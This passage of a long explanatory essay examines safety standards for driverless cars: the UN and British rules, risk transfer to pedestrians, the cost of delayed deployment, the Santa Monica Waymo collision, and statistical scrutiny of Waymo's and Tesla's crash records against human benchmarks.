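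The United Nations forum on vehicle regulations approved similar rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case and show that it manages safety properly as an organisation. The draft quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The text, listed as number 185 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers vehicles from light quadricycles to buses and lorries. The department expected it to come into force in early 2027. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning and warned against treating them as proof that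 the technology works.

### Careful drivers and average drivers

The gap between an average driver and a careful one can be large, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while reckless or impaired drivers cover the other 10% and have ten. The average is then

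$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

crashes per million miles. A machine would have to be about 47% safer than the average merely to match the careful drivers. A machine that was 10% safer than average would pass the German Commission's test and fail the British one by a wide margin.

The phrase "careful and competent" is familiar in British law. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that it is the benchmark for judging human drivers. A court can apply it to one person's conduct on one occasion, but applying it to a fleet is harder because nobody publishes crash rates for careful drivers as a group.

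The British government proposes to judge the cars by their behaviour. Its draft statement of safety principles, published on 17 June 2026, sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lower of the two levels that the Act allows. Under its ten principles, cars should, among other things, obey traffic law, predict hazards as well as react to them, adapt to road and weather conditions, and take particular care around children and disabled people. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

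The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to yield statistically useful crash rates, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures become available only after the minister must decide. The department also declined to set a higher standard than "careful and competent", partly because companies said that nobody could define or measure one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the chosen standard was too low for machines that never tire, while others thought a higher one would delay the benefits.

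The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This seems to me the weakest step in the British scheme if an examiner checks the behaviour in a limited set of tests.

A person who drives well in an hour-long test can probably cope with streets the examiner didn't choose, but a robotaxi might pass the same test and still lose track of a pedestrian under its bumper. The Act partly guards against this by also requiring the minister to assess the fleet's actual performance every year.

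Dutch officials are considering a stricter reading of the "careful and competent" driver standard for automated lane keeping. They define this driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two regulators could therefore use the same legal wording but approve different cars.

### A machine that helps occupants and harms pedestrians

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot, and a fleet of driverless cars that replaced them would injure 30 in vehicles and 30 on foot. Total injuries would fall by 40%, from 100 to 60, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 50%, from 20 to 30. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers total harm but raises it for some group.

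Under a positive risk balance, the weighted sum of the machine's injuries must be smaller than that of human drivers. If $M_g$ and $H_g$ are the injuries that machines and humans cause in group $g$, and $w_g$ is the weight given to an injury in that group, the condition is

$$\sum_g w_g M_g < \sum_g w_g H_g$$

With equal weights, the machine passes easily. But a car usually hurts a pedestrian more severely than it hurts its own passengers. If an injury to a pedestrian counts as $w$ injuries to an occupant, the machine causes $30 + 30w$ units of harm and human drivers cause $80 + 20w$. The machine causes less harm only when $w$ is below 5, so whoever chooses the weights can change whether it passes.

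Applying the careful and competent standard also requires an estimate of how many people careful drivers would injure. If they injured 40% fewer people than average drivers in both groups, they would injure 48 occupants and 12 pedestrians. The machine injures the same total, 60, but two and a half times as many pedestrians.

| Standard | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance, all injuries weighted equally | 60 against 100 | Passes |
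| Careful and competent driver, total injuries | 60 against 60 | Just passes |
| Careful and competent driver, each group separately | Pedestrians: 30 against 12 | Fails |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, "overall level of risk" | 60 against 60, if "overall" means the total | Just passes |
| Absence of unreasonable risk, ISO wording | No number; depends on what society accepts | Open |
| Britain's draft principle on safety for all | Pedestrians: 30 against 20 | Probably fails |

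The result in the last row depends on the word "disproportionate". The draft principle tells manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A 50% rise for people who gain nothing from the ride looks disproportionate, but a company could reply that ten more injured pedestrians is a modest increase compared with fifty fewer injured occupants. Elsewhere in the same document, the department says more strictly that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. The machine clearly fails under that wording. The final text would be easier to apply if it used the stricter wording or put a figure on "disproportionate".

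### Why a better average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen reject positive risk balance as a sufficient test, partly because of risk transfer, which can shift harm between neighbourhoods as well as between occupants and pedestrians. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 (15%) happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the country's busiest emergency crews. If robotaxis were worse there than elsewhere, a citywide average would conceal it. The count doesn't show that they are, since the district also has more emergencies for them to obstruct.

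Negligent behaviour is another reason. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine answering an emergency call with its siren and lights on, injuring a passenger. Traffic law required the robotaxi to give way. A human driver could not excuse such a crash by pointing to the crashes she had avoided that year, and on this view a company shouldn't be able to either.

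This argument is sound, but it supports a narrower remedy than keeping the cars off the road. A regulator can let a fleet drive because it lowers total harm and still order the company to fix specific faults. NHTSA already works roughly this way. Koopman and Widen note that it looks for specific defects behind a pattern of losses and has not historically considered whether a vehicle improves safety on balance. Taking a safer fleet off the road over one fault makes sense only if the fault is serious or the company can't fix it promptly.

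Crash statistics may miss the harm driverless cars do when they obstruct emergency services. Nobody definitively traced an injury to any of the obstructions in San Francisco, and a robotaxi standing still outside a fire station doesn't count as a crash. But if an ambulance reaches a heart attack patient four minutes late, the delay may harm the patient, and a doctor will probably record only the heart attack. The British draft addresses this by making safe interaction with emergency services a separate principle.

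Koopman and Widen also ask which kinds of travel robotaxis replace. Bus and train travel is much safer than car travel, so a robotaxi can be safer than a human driver and still make a city's travel more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger-mile carries 10 units of risk by ordinary car, 5 by robotaxi and 1 by bus. Each mile switched from car to robotaxi removes 5 units, and each mile switched from bus to robotaxi adds 4. The service then improves safety only if more than four-ninths of its passenger-miles would otherwise have been by car. The British Act's second aim could cover this effect, because it compares road safety with what it would "otherwise be".

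Nolte and colleagues share the concern about narrow definitions, but doubt that engineers need new ones. The ordinary definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and "harm" can include violations of values such as legality or mobility. They also warn against writing rules as though safety meant no risk at all. A car that stopped for every uncertainty would rarely hurt anyone, but it would be almost useless for transport. UN Regulation 157 allows for some risk, since it requires manufacturers to prevent collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

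### The cost of waiting

Any requirement beyond being safer than human drivers may delay cars that would save lives. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated the effect of such a delay. It compared allowing driverless cars on American roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran the comparison under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how fast people would adopt them.

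The permissive policy saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over about 30 years, waiting at best resulted in a similar death toll and at worst led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A simplified version of the model shows why the result is so consistent. If $D$ is the number of people who would die in a year with only human drivers, $a$ the share of miles that driverless cars cover, and $s$ the proportion by which they are safer, the lives saved that year are

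$$D \times a \times s$$

Early release makes $a$ positive sooner. If $s$ is also positive, and early release never reduces either number later, then early release can't do worse than waiting. The simulations estimate how much is lost by waiting, but the direction of the result follows almost directly from those assumptions.

The early benefit is also small compared with the later one. Take 40,000 deaths a year, close to recent American totals, and suppose that for five years driverless cars cover 5% of miles and are 10% safer. They save 200 lives a year, or 1,000 in total. Suppose that the cars later become 90% safer and cover 30% of miles. They then save 10,800 lives a year, about 900 a month. Five weeks of the later stage therefore saves about as many lives as all five years of the early one, so a scandal over the early cars that delayed the later stage by five weeks would cancel the early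 gain, while early driving experience that brought it forward by five weeks would double the gain.

The main disagreement is about how early release affects later progress. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that driverless cars would improve faster with experience on real roads, which is still plausible. They also recognised that people may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from other people. A bad crash can set a company back by years, and a resulting ban could hold back competitors with safer cars.

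Several other findings would overturn the result. The cars might turn out not to be 10% safer, since a margin that small is hard to measure before release. Cheap rides might add traffic or draw passengers from buses. Human driving might also become safer as ordinary cars get better automatic braking, so a car that is 10% safer than the average driver one year could be no safer a few years later. And because Kalra and Groves counted total deaths, their model doesn't show whether more of those killed would be pedestrians.

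This result is a strong argument against requiring near-perfection, but a weaker one against the careful and competent standard, which may be much easier to reach than a 90% improvement. It also doesn't count against a cap on extra risk to pedestrians when a company can meet the cap quickly, for instance by lowering speeds on crowded streets. If the machine in the earlier example needed a year's work to cut pedestrian injuries to 20, holding it back would mean 40 more injuries in total that year. The regulator would owe an explanation to the injured occupants if it insisted on the delay, or to the injured pedestrians if it didn't.

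### How much safer people want the machine to be

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people. They gave different respondents different accident frequencies, for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, and asked whether that risk was acceptable. They then fitted a curve to the answers for each kind of vehicle and compared the frequencies that the same share of people would accept.

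To win the same acceptance, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, a 75% to 80% reduction in risk. Half the respondents hoped for about one-hundredth of the current risk. The first demand is close to the 75% threshold, and Kalra and Groves found that waiting for that threshold would lead to many more deaths.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the causes in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, and identified two. One is that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. The other is that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver may still seem less safe than their own driving. The researchers found both tendencies hard to shift, and suggested that companies may be wrong to promote the cars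 mainly on safety.

British research found something similar. In six workshops held in three places for the Department for Transport, participants gave moderate support to the careful and competent benchmark. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's level. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of crash rates.

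These answers don't establish what the standard should be. Respondents can demand a hundredfold improvement at no loss to themselves, and they aren't asked to consider the people who would die during the wait. Hundreds of thousands of people a week now choose to ride in robotaxis, which suggests that people become less demanding once a service exists. But pedestrians haven't chosen the risk, so ridership is poor evidence of what they accept. The surveys are more useful as a warning about public backlash, which could reverse the RAND result. A regulator may have good reason to require more than a 10% improvement simply because the public would not forgive the early crashes.

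### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left at a stop sign. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, passed in front of it and ran into the road from behind a large SUV.

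The car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. It braked, hit the child near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The car stayed in its lane until a remote assistance employee in Michigan, who had called emergency services, directed it to the side of the road. Local police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

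Waymo presented the collision as evidence of its cars' safety. In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the company said that its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If that is right, the human driver's collision would have had more than five times the energy, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed.

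But "the same situation" includes the car's speed when the girl appeared. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes a model of this general kind and deals with how quickly an attentive driver responds once a crash is imminent. Such a comparison tests reactions but leaves out whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, beside a line of cars with children getting out.

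Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every foot. From 17 mph to 6 mph, the square falls by

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253$$

and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. If the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked equally hard, it would have stopped short of her from any speed up to roughly 16 mph. An adjacent school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact, a distance that a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone.

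Waymo's hypothetical human driver reacts later than the car and has time to slow only from 17 mph to 14. By the same method, a driver with that delay who braked as hard as the car did would have stopped before reaching the girl if they had been driving at 10 mph. Whether a careful driver would have gone that slowly on that street is a matter of judgement, since 17 mph was well below the limit and plenty of parents on the school run surely drive faster.

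A positive risk balance can't settle the case, because a single minor injury hardly changes a fleet's total. The car probably did well compared with an average driver, who might have been going faster and reacted later. Whether it met the careful and competent standard is uncertain and depends mostly on what the software did before the girl was visible. The British draft would raise the same issue, since under it cars should predict hazards and take particular care around children.

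American investigators are asking about this too. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Waymo has answered the agency's questions about how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the published copy.

Neither investigation has a published outcome. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by early September. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November carried in The Straits Times, mentions NHTSA's inquiry into the collision but gives no result. Until one of the agencies publishes how the software chooses its speed near schools, outsiders can check Waymo's claim about braking but not whether its car approached the school as a careful driver would.

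## Measure whether the machine makes driving safer

One collision, such as the one in Santa Monica, can't show whether a fleet causes less harm than the drivers it replaces. That requires comparing the fleet's crashes per mile with the rate for people driving on comparable roads, which researchers call the human benchmark. The comparison will be wrong if the two rates don't measure the same things. For the worst outcomes, even a large fleet may not have driven enough miles for its rate to be reliable.

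### How many miles without a death are enough

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury. Waymo (2026) estimated that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. If crashes happen independently, the chance of having none when $\mu$ are expected is $e^{-\mu}$, so typical drivers would have had about a 30% chance of matching Waymo's record.

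Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. If a fleet had the same rate $r$ and drove $n$ miles, it could expect $rn$ deaths, and the chance of none would be $e^{-rn}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer, this chance must be no higher than 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

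A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. The 95% confidence level means that a fleet no better than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the fleet is safer. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Small improvements are much harder to detect. Suppose driverless cars were 10% safer than human drivers, the margin at which RAND's permissive policy would have let them on the road. By Kalra and Paddock's method, the cars would have to drive about 22 billion miles, and about 220 people would die, before researchers could detect the difference from deaths alone.

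The answer also depends on which human rate goes into the formula. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, gives more recent figures for the urban areas where Waymo operated. Excluding freeways, human drivers there were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles between 2021 and 2024, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 1.09, because it counts a fatal collision between two cars twice, once for each driver. But it is suitable for comparison with a fleet's rate that includes every fatal crash its own cars are in.

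By June 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, all American roads, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 16 months |
| Involvement in a fatal crash, Waymo's urban areas without freeways, 2021–24 | 2.2 | 136 million | 8 months |
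| Involvement in a crash causing serious injury or death, Waymo's own benchmark | 21 | 14 million | Under 4 weeks |

All these times assume the cars stay the same. If a new version of the software drives differently, miles from the old version are weaker evidence about how safe the new version is. Waymo mostly pools the miles from every version, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group, but a good long-run average could hide a recent version that is worse.

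In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except the miles it has driven. The contributor argues that no company would put a car on the road without other reasons to trust it, and that the miles add to those reasons. The contributor still thinks strong claims are hard to prove, because confidence after the driving depends heavily on how much confidence the company could justify before it.

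### Three serious crashes where people would have had 38

Waymo publishes its record on a regularly updated web page. It reported 170.7 million miles with no human driver through December 2025. Its cars had 0.02 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.22.

Those rounded rates make it hard to see how few crashes there were. Waymo also reported a reduction of 92.11%, or 35 fewer crashes. If human drivers would have had $E$ crashes, then

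$$0.9211 \times E = 35, \quad \text{so} \quad E = 38$$

and Waymo had 3. With different luck, the same cars could easily have had one or six. A 95% Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages that fit a count of 3. Its upper end is the average $\mu$ at which a count of 3 or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$e^{-\mu}\left(1 + \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{2} + \frac{\mu^3}{6}\right) = 0.025$$

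This gives about 8.8. The lower end, at which a count of 3 or more would have a 2.5% chance, is about 0.6. Compared with 38, these are reductions of 77% and 98%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. A mistaken benchmark could explain it, but it would have to be more than four times too high.

The newest edition covers the period to June 2026 and includes Atlanta. The crash counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

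| | To December 2025 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with no human driver | 170.7 million | 271.3 million |
| Serious crashes per million miles, Waymo and benchmark | 0.02 and 0.22 | 0.01 and 0.21 |
| Serious crashes, Waymo and expected | 3 and 38 | 3 and 58 |
| Reduction in serious crashes | 92% | 95% |
| Any-injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and benchmark | 0.71 and 3.90 | 0.67 and 3.77 |
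| Any-injury crashes, Waymo and expected | 122 and 666 | 183 and 1,024 |
| Reduction in any-injury crashes | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's count of serious crashes didn't rise over another 100 million miles. This is weak evidence of improvement, because at its earlier rate Waymo would have had only about 1.8 more on average, with about a 17% chance of none. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category when it can't get a police report before publication.

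Waymo's method also counts its own crashes differently from human drivers' crashes. Waymo requests a police report only when its own crash report lists an alleged serious or fatal injury, and it counts the crash only if the police rated the injury as incapacitating or fatal. A human driver's crash is counted on the police rating alone. If Waymo reported an injury as moderate and the police rated it as incapacitating, the crash would be missing from Waymo's total, but the same crash between two human drivers would count.

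The figures for any injury and for airbag deployment avoid this double filter. Both show an 82% reduction and include far more crashes, so they are probably safer to quote than the 95% figure.

The reductions extend to people outside the cars. Up to June 2026, Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. It had 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65, and 8 that injured motorcyclists, compared with 43. These figures show no sign that risk shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, as it did in the last section's example.

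The smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes, with 88 that injured someone compared with 169 expected. At intersections there were 15 compared with 404.

### Where the human benchmark comes from

Waymo calculates a human crash rate by dividing the crashes in state databases of police reports by official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. The comparison covers only passenger vehicles, and its newest edition still excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to compare statistically. Waymo's record therefore can't help a regulator judge the freeway driving that the company paused in November.

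NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the reported rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the newest any-injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct its serious-injury and airbag-deployment benchmarks, which may make its cars look slightly worse than they are in those comparisons. It acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities, so a national correction may not fit any one of them.

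Location matters more than the correction. Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more often per mile. In January 2025, Waymo began weighting the benchmark by where its cars drive (Waymo, 2025). It also began counting injuries of unknown severity in its own crashes, a change that can only have raised its total.

San Francisco shows how much the choice of area can matter. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. Correcting their rate for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.87, still less than a third of Waymo's benchmark.

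Differences in method explain some of that gap, but it is hard to tell how much. Teoh and colleagues measured the whole urban area, presumably including quiet suburbs, and didn't weight it by where Waymo drives. Many of California's crash records also lacked map coordinates, so the researchers matched place names instead and may have missed some crashes.

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes Waymo would expect human drivers to have over the same miles. If the human crash rate in San Francisco is 1.87 rather than 6.71, the reduction falls from 90% to 64% there and from 82% to about 71% across all five areas. Waymo's cars would still look much safer than human drivers, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 82%.

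The benchmark also describes the average driver, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". A regulator applying the careful and competent driver standard would need the crash rate of careful drivers, which is hard to calculate without knowing how many miles those drivers drive.

Waymo's any-injury rate is less than a fifth of the benchmark, and it includes crashes that other people caused. To match it, careful drivers would have to avoid more than four-fifths of the average driver's injury crashes. This seems unlikely, since other people run into careful drivers too. But this comparison covers the fleet as a whole, so it doesn't establish that the cars drive carefully in every setting, such as outside a school.

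Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a safety driver aboard crashed about as often as human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo says no public source gives crashes and miles for ride-hail drivers across the range of outcomes it measures.

### Mismatched counts and empty cars

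A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. For 2022, Waymo cites about 5.9 million crashes reported to American police, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's own record counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look more than 70% worse than them.

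Raw crash reports are just as misleading. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, which few people would call the police about. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes from all companies and thought that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have reported, only 22% of them.

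Empty cars make driverless cars look safer in comparisons of injuries. A human-driven car always has at least one person aboard who could get hurt, but about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of driverless crashes had nobody inside. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars lower the injury rate in driverless crashes across several companies. Somebody was injured in 28% of crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The paper is a single-author preprint with only 80 crashes in the occupied group, and cars carrying passengers may also take different routes at different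 hours.

Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer to the suspicion that empty cars explain the whole result, but it doesn't address harm per useful trip, since empty miles carry nobody. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, as is nearly true in California, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become about 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. That is still 64% below the benchmark, even though the benchmark doesn't exclude the empty miles of human taxi drivers.

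### Peer review, insurance claims and independent checks

Waymo's researchers have published their method in academic journals. Their largest published study, which appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the same results. Peer reviewers can check whether a comparison is sensible, but not whether each crash report is accurate.

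Insurance claims are another source of evidence. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims that other people made against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. An early study over 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims against Waymo's cars and no injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. It found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

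Swiss Re also compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven vehicles, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%. This helps to answer the objection that the results come from comparing modern cars with old ones, though the "newer" vehicles were from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's page still lists the second study as under peer review. Insurance claims are useful partly because they depend on who was liable, whereas Waymo's own counts include every crash regardless of fault.

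The IIHS study is the most independent check so far. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' written crash reports, judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police, and compared the totals with police records. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

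The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were just two crashes, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars about 40% less often, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no difference.

The study still depends on what the companies write. Jang found 512 crashes where the company's form named a police agency, but in at least 237 of them the written account didn't mention the police. At least 20 of the 112 accounts of crashes with an airbag deployment didn't mention the deployment. An analyst who judges severity from the accounts alone will miss some serious crashes, although Teoh and colleagues also used the separate airbag field.

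Their results allow a rough check on this problem. They found police involvement in 16% of the crashes they judged unreportable, 42% of the borderline ones and 68% of the reportable ones. Applying these shares to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement instead of the 64 they counted, which lowers the reduction from 68% to about 59%. This is only an approximation because the shares combine all companies' crashes, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

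Jang also warns against treating Waymo as typical. In the federal data, Waymo describes a driverless car as having no operator, while its former competitor Cruise described one as having a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes with no operator gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other, so a study that appears to cover driverless cars in general would be almost entirely about Waymo.

Critics also complain, according to Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, that there have been few severe crashes to study, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The restriction to mapped roads limits where the result applies more than it undermines the result, since the benchmark comes from the same areas. The source of the evidence is a stronger objection, because even the IIHS researchers had to take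 the mileage from Waymo, and an error in it would affect every rate in this section.

### What the record can't yet show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for any company's automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Human drivers are involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million driverless miles, and the chance of none would have been about one in three. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

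By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than five times as far. Over that distance, human drivers crashing at the same rate would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately but includes them among its serious crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has counted were fatal.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal. If one or none was, human drivers would have done as well less than 2% of the time. If all three were, human drivers would have done as well about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths and will publish the comparison later. In the meantime, it could say how many of the three were fatal.

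The estimate of six is also probably too high. The IIHS figures include fast main roads, and at least a fifth of the human drivers' crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph. None of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads that fast, and nearly half were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less. Low-speed crashes are less often fatal, so human drivers on Waymo's streets would presumably have had fewer fatal crashes than the average suggests.

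Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That makes a large reduction in deaths plausible, because many human drivers cause fatal crashes by speeding or driving drunk. But software may also cause deaths in ways that no human driver would, and those wouldn't appear in reconstructions of human crashes.

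### Tesla's much shorter record

Tesla had driven about 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and claimed a million by early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The company said there had been no notable incidents up to July. At the rate that Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, people would be expected to have about 1.2 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, so there is roughly a 29% chance that they would also have had none.

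The 1.2 million miles Tesla's cars had driven by mid-October are too few to judge severe crashes well. Even if the cars had no severe crash in that distance, human drivers would also have had none about four times out of five.

"Notable" is also much vaguer than Waymo's categories. Teslarati elsewhere describes the claim as covering only incidents that Tesla's vehicles caused. Teoh and colleagues thought that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 police-reportable crashes. If Waymo similarly left those out, its crash rate would fall by 84% without any change in how its cars drive. Tesla also hasn't released a breakdown of its first million miles by city, so outsiders can't choose the right human benchmark for them.

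Tesla also makes safety claims for the supervised system in its private cars, which has covered far more miles than its robotaxis. These claims can't make up for the robotaxis' short record, partly because people use the two on different roads. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and four on city streets, with or without the system. If 80% of the miles owners drive with the system are on freeways, they will have 1.6 crashes per million miles. If drivers in general do 40% of their driving on freeways, they will have 2.8. The system will appear 43% safer even though it hasn't prevented any crashes.

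Using different definitions of a crash can have a similar effect. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles but 1.61 in which an airbag deploys. A company that counted only airbag crashes for its own cars, and compared them with all injury crashes for human drivers, would report a 57% reduction even if its cars drove exactly like people.

Human supervision is the hardest difference to correct for. When a driver grabs the wheel in time, the crash that the software would have caused never enters the data, so the crash rate measures the driver and the software together. In September 2026 Tesla began releasing a version of its software that can also take over from a person driving manually if a collision is imminent. If the car still crashes, Tesla has to decide whether to count the crash against the person or the software.

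Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. California collects mileage from companies that test or run automated cars there, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used those filings. For a comparison across three states, Teoh and colleagues could use only Waymo's mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily. They want every company to report its mileage each month, broken down by location and by whether the driving was supervised or driverless. Until Congress or NHTSA requires this, a city or state with power over permits could ask for the same figures before it lets a fleet expand.

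## Check whether a human supervisor can do the job left to them

When a car's record is too short to justify letting it drive alone, companies and regulators usually put someone behind the wheel to supervise it. The supervisor has to watch hours of competent driving, notice the one mistake that matters and correct it, perhaps within two seconds. Psychologists have studied similar jobs since the 1940s and found that people do them badly. Relying on a supervisor can even make a car more dangerous if engineers leave out other protections because a person is there to catch mistakes.

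### The jobs that automation leaves behind

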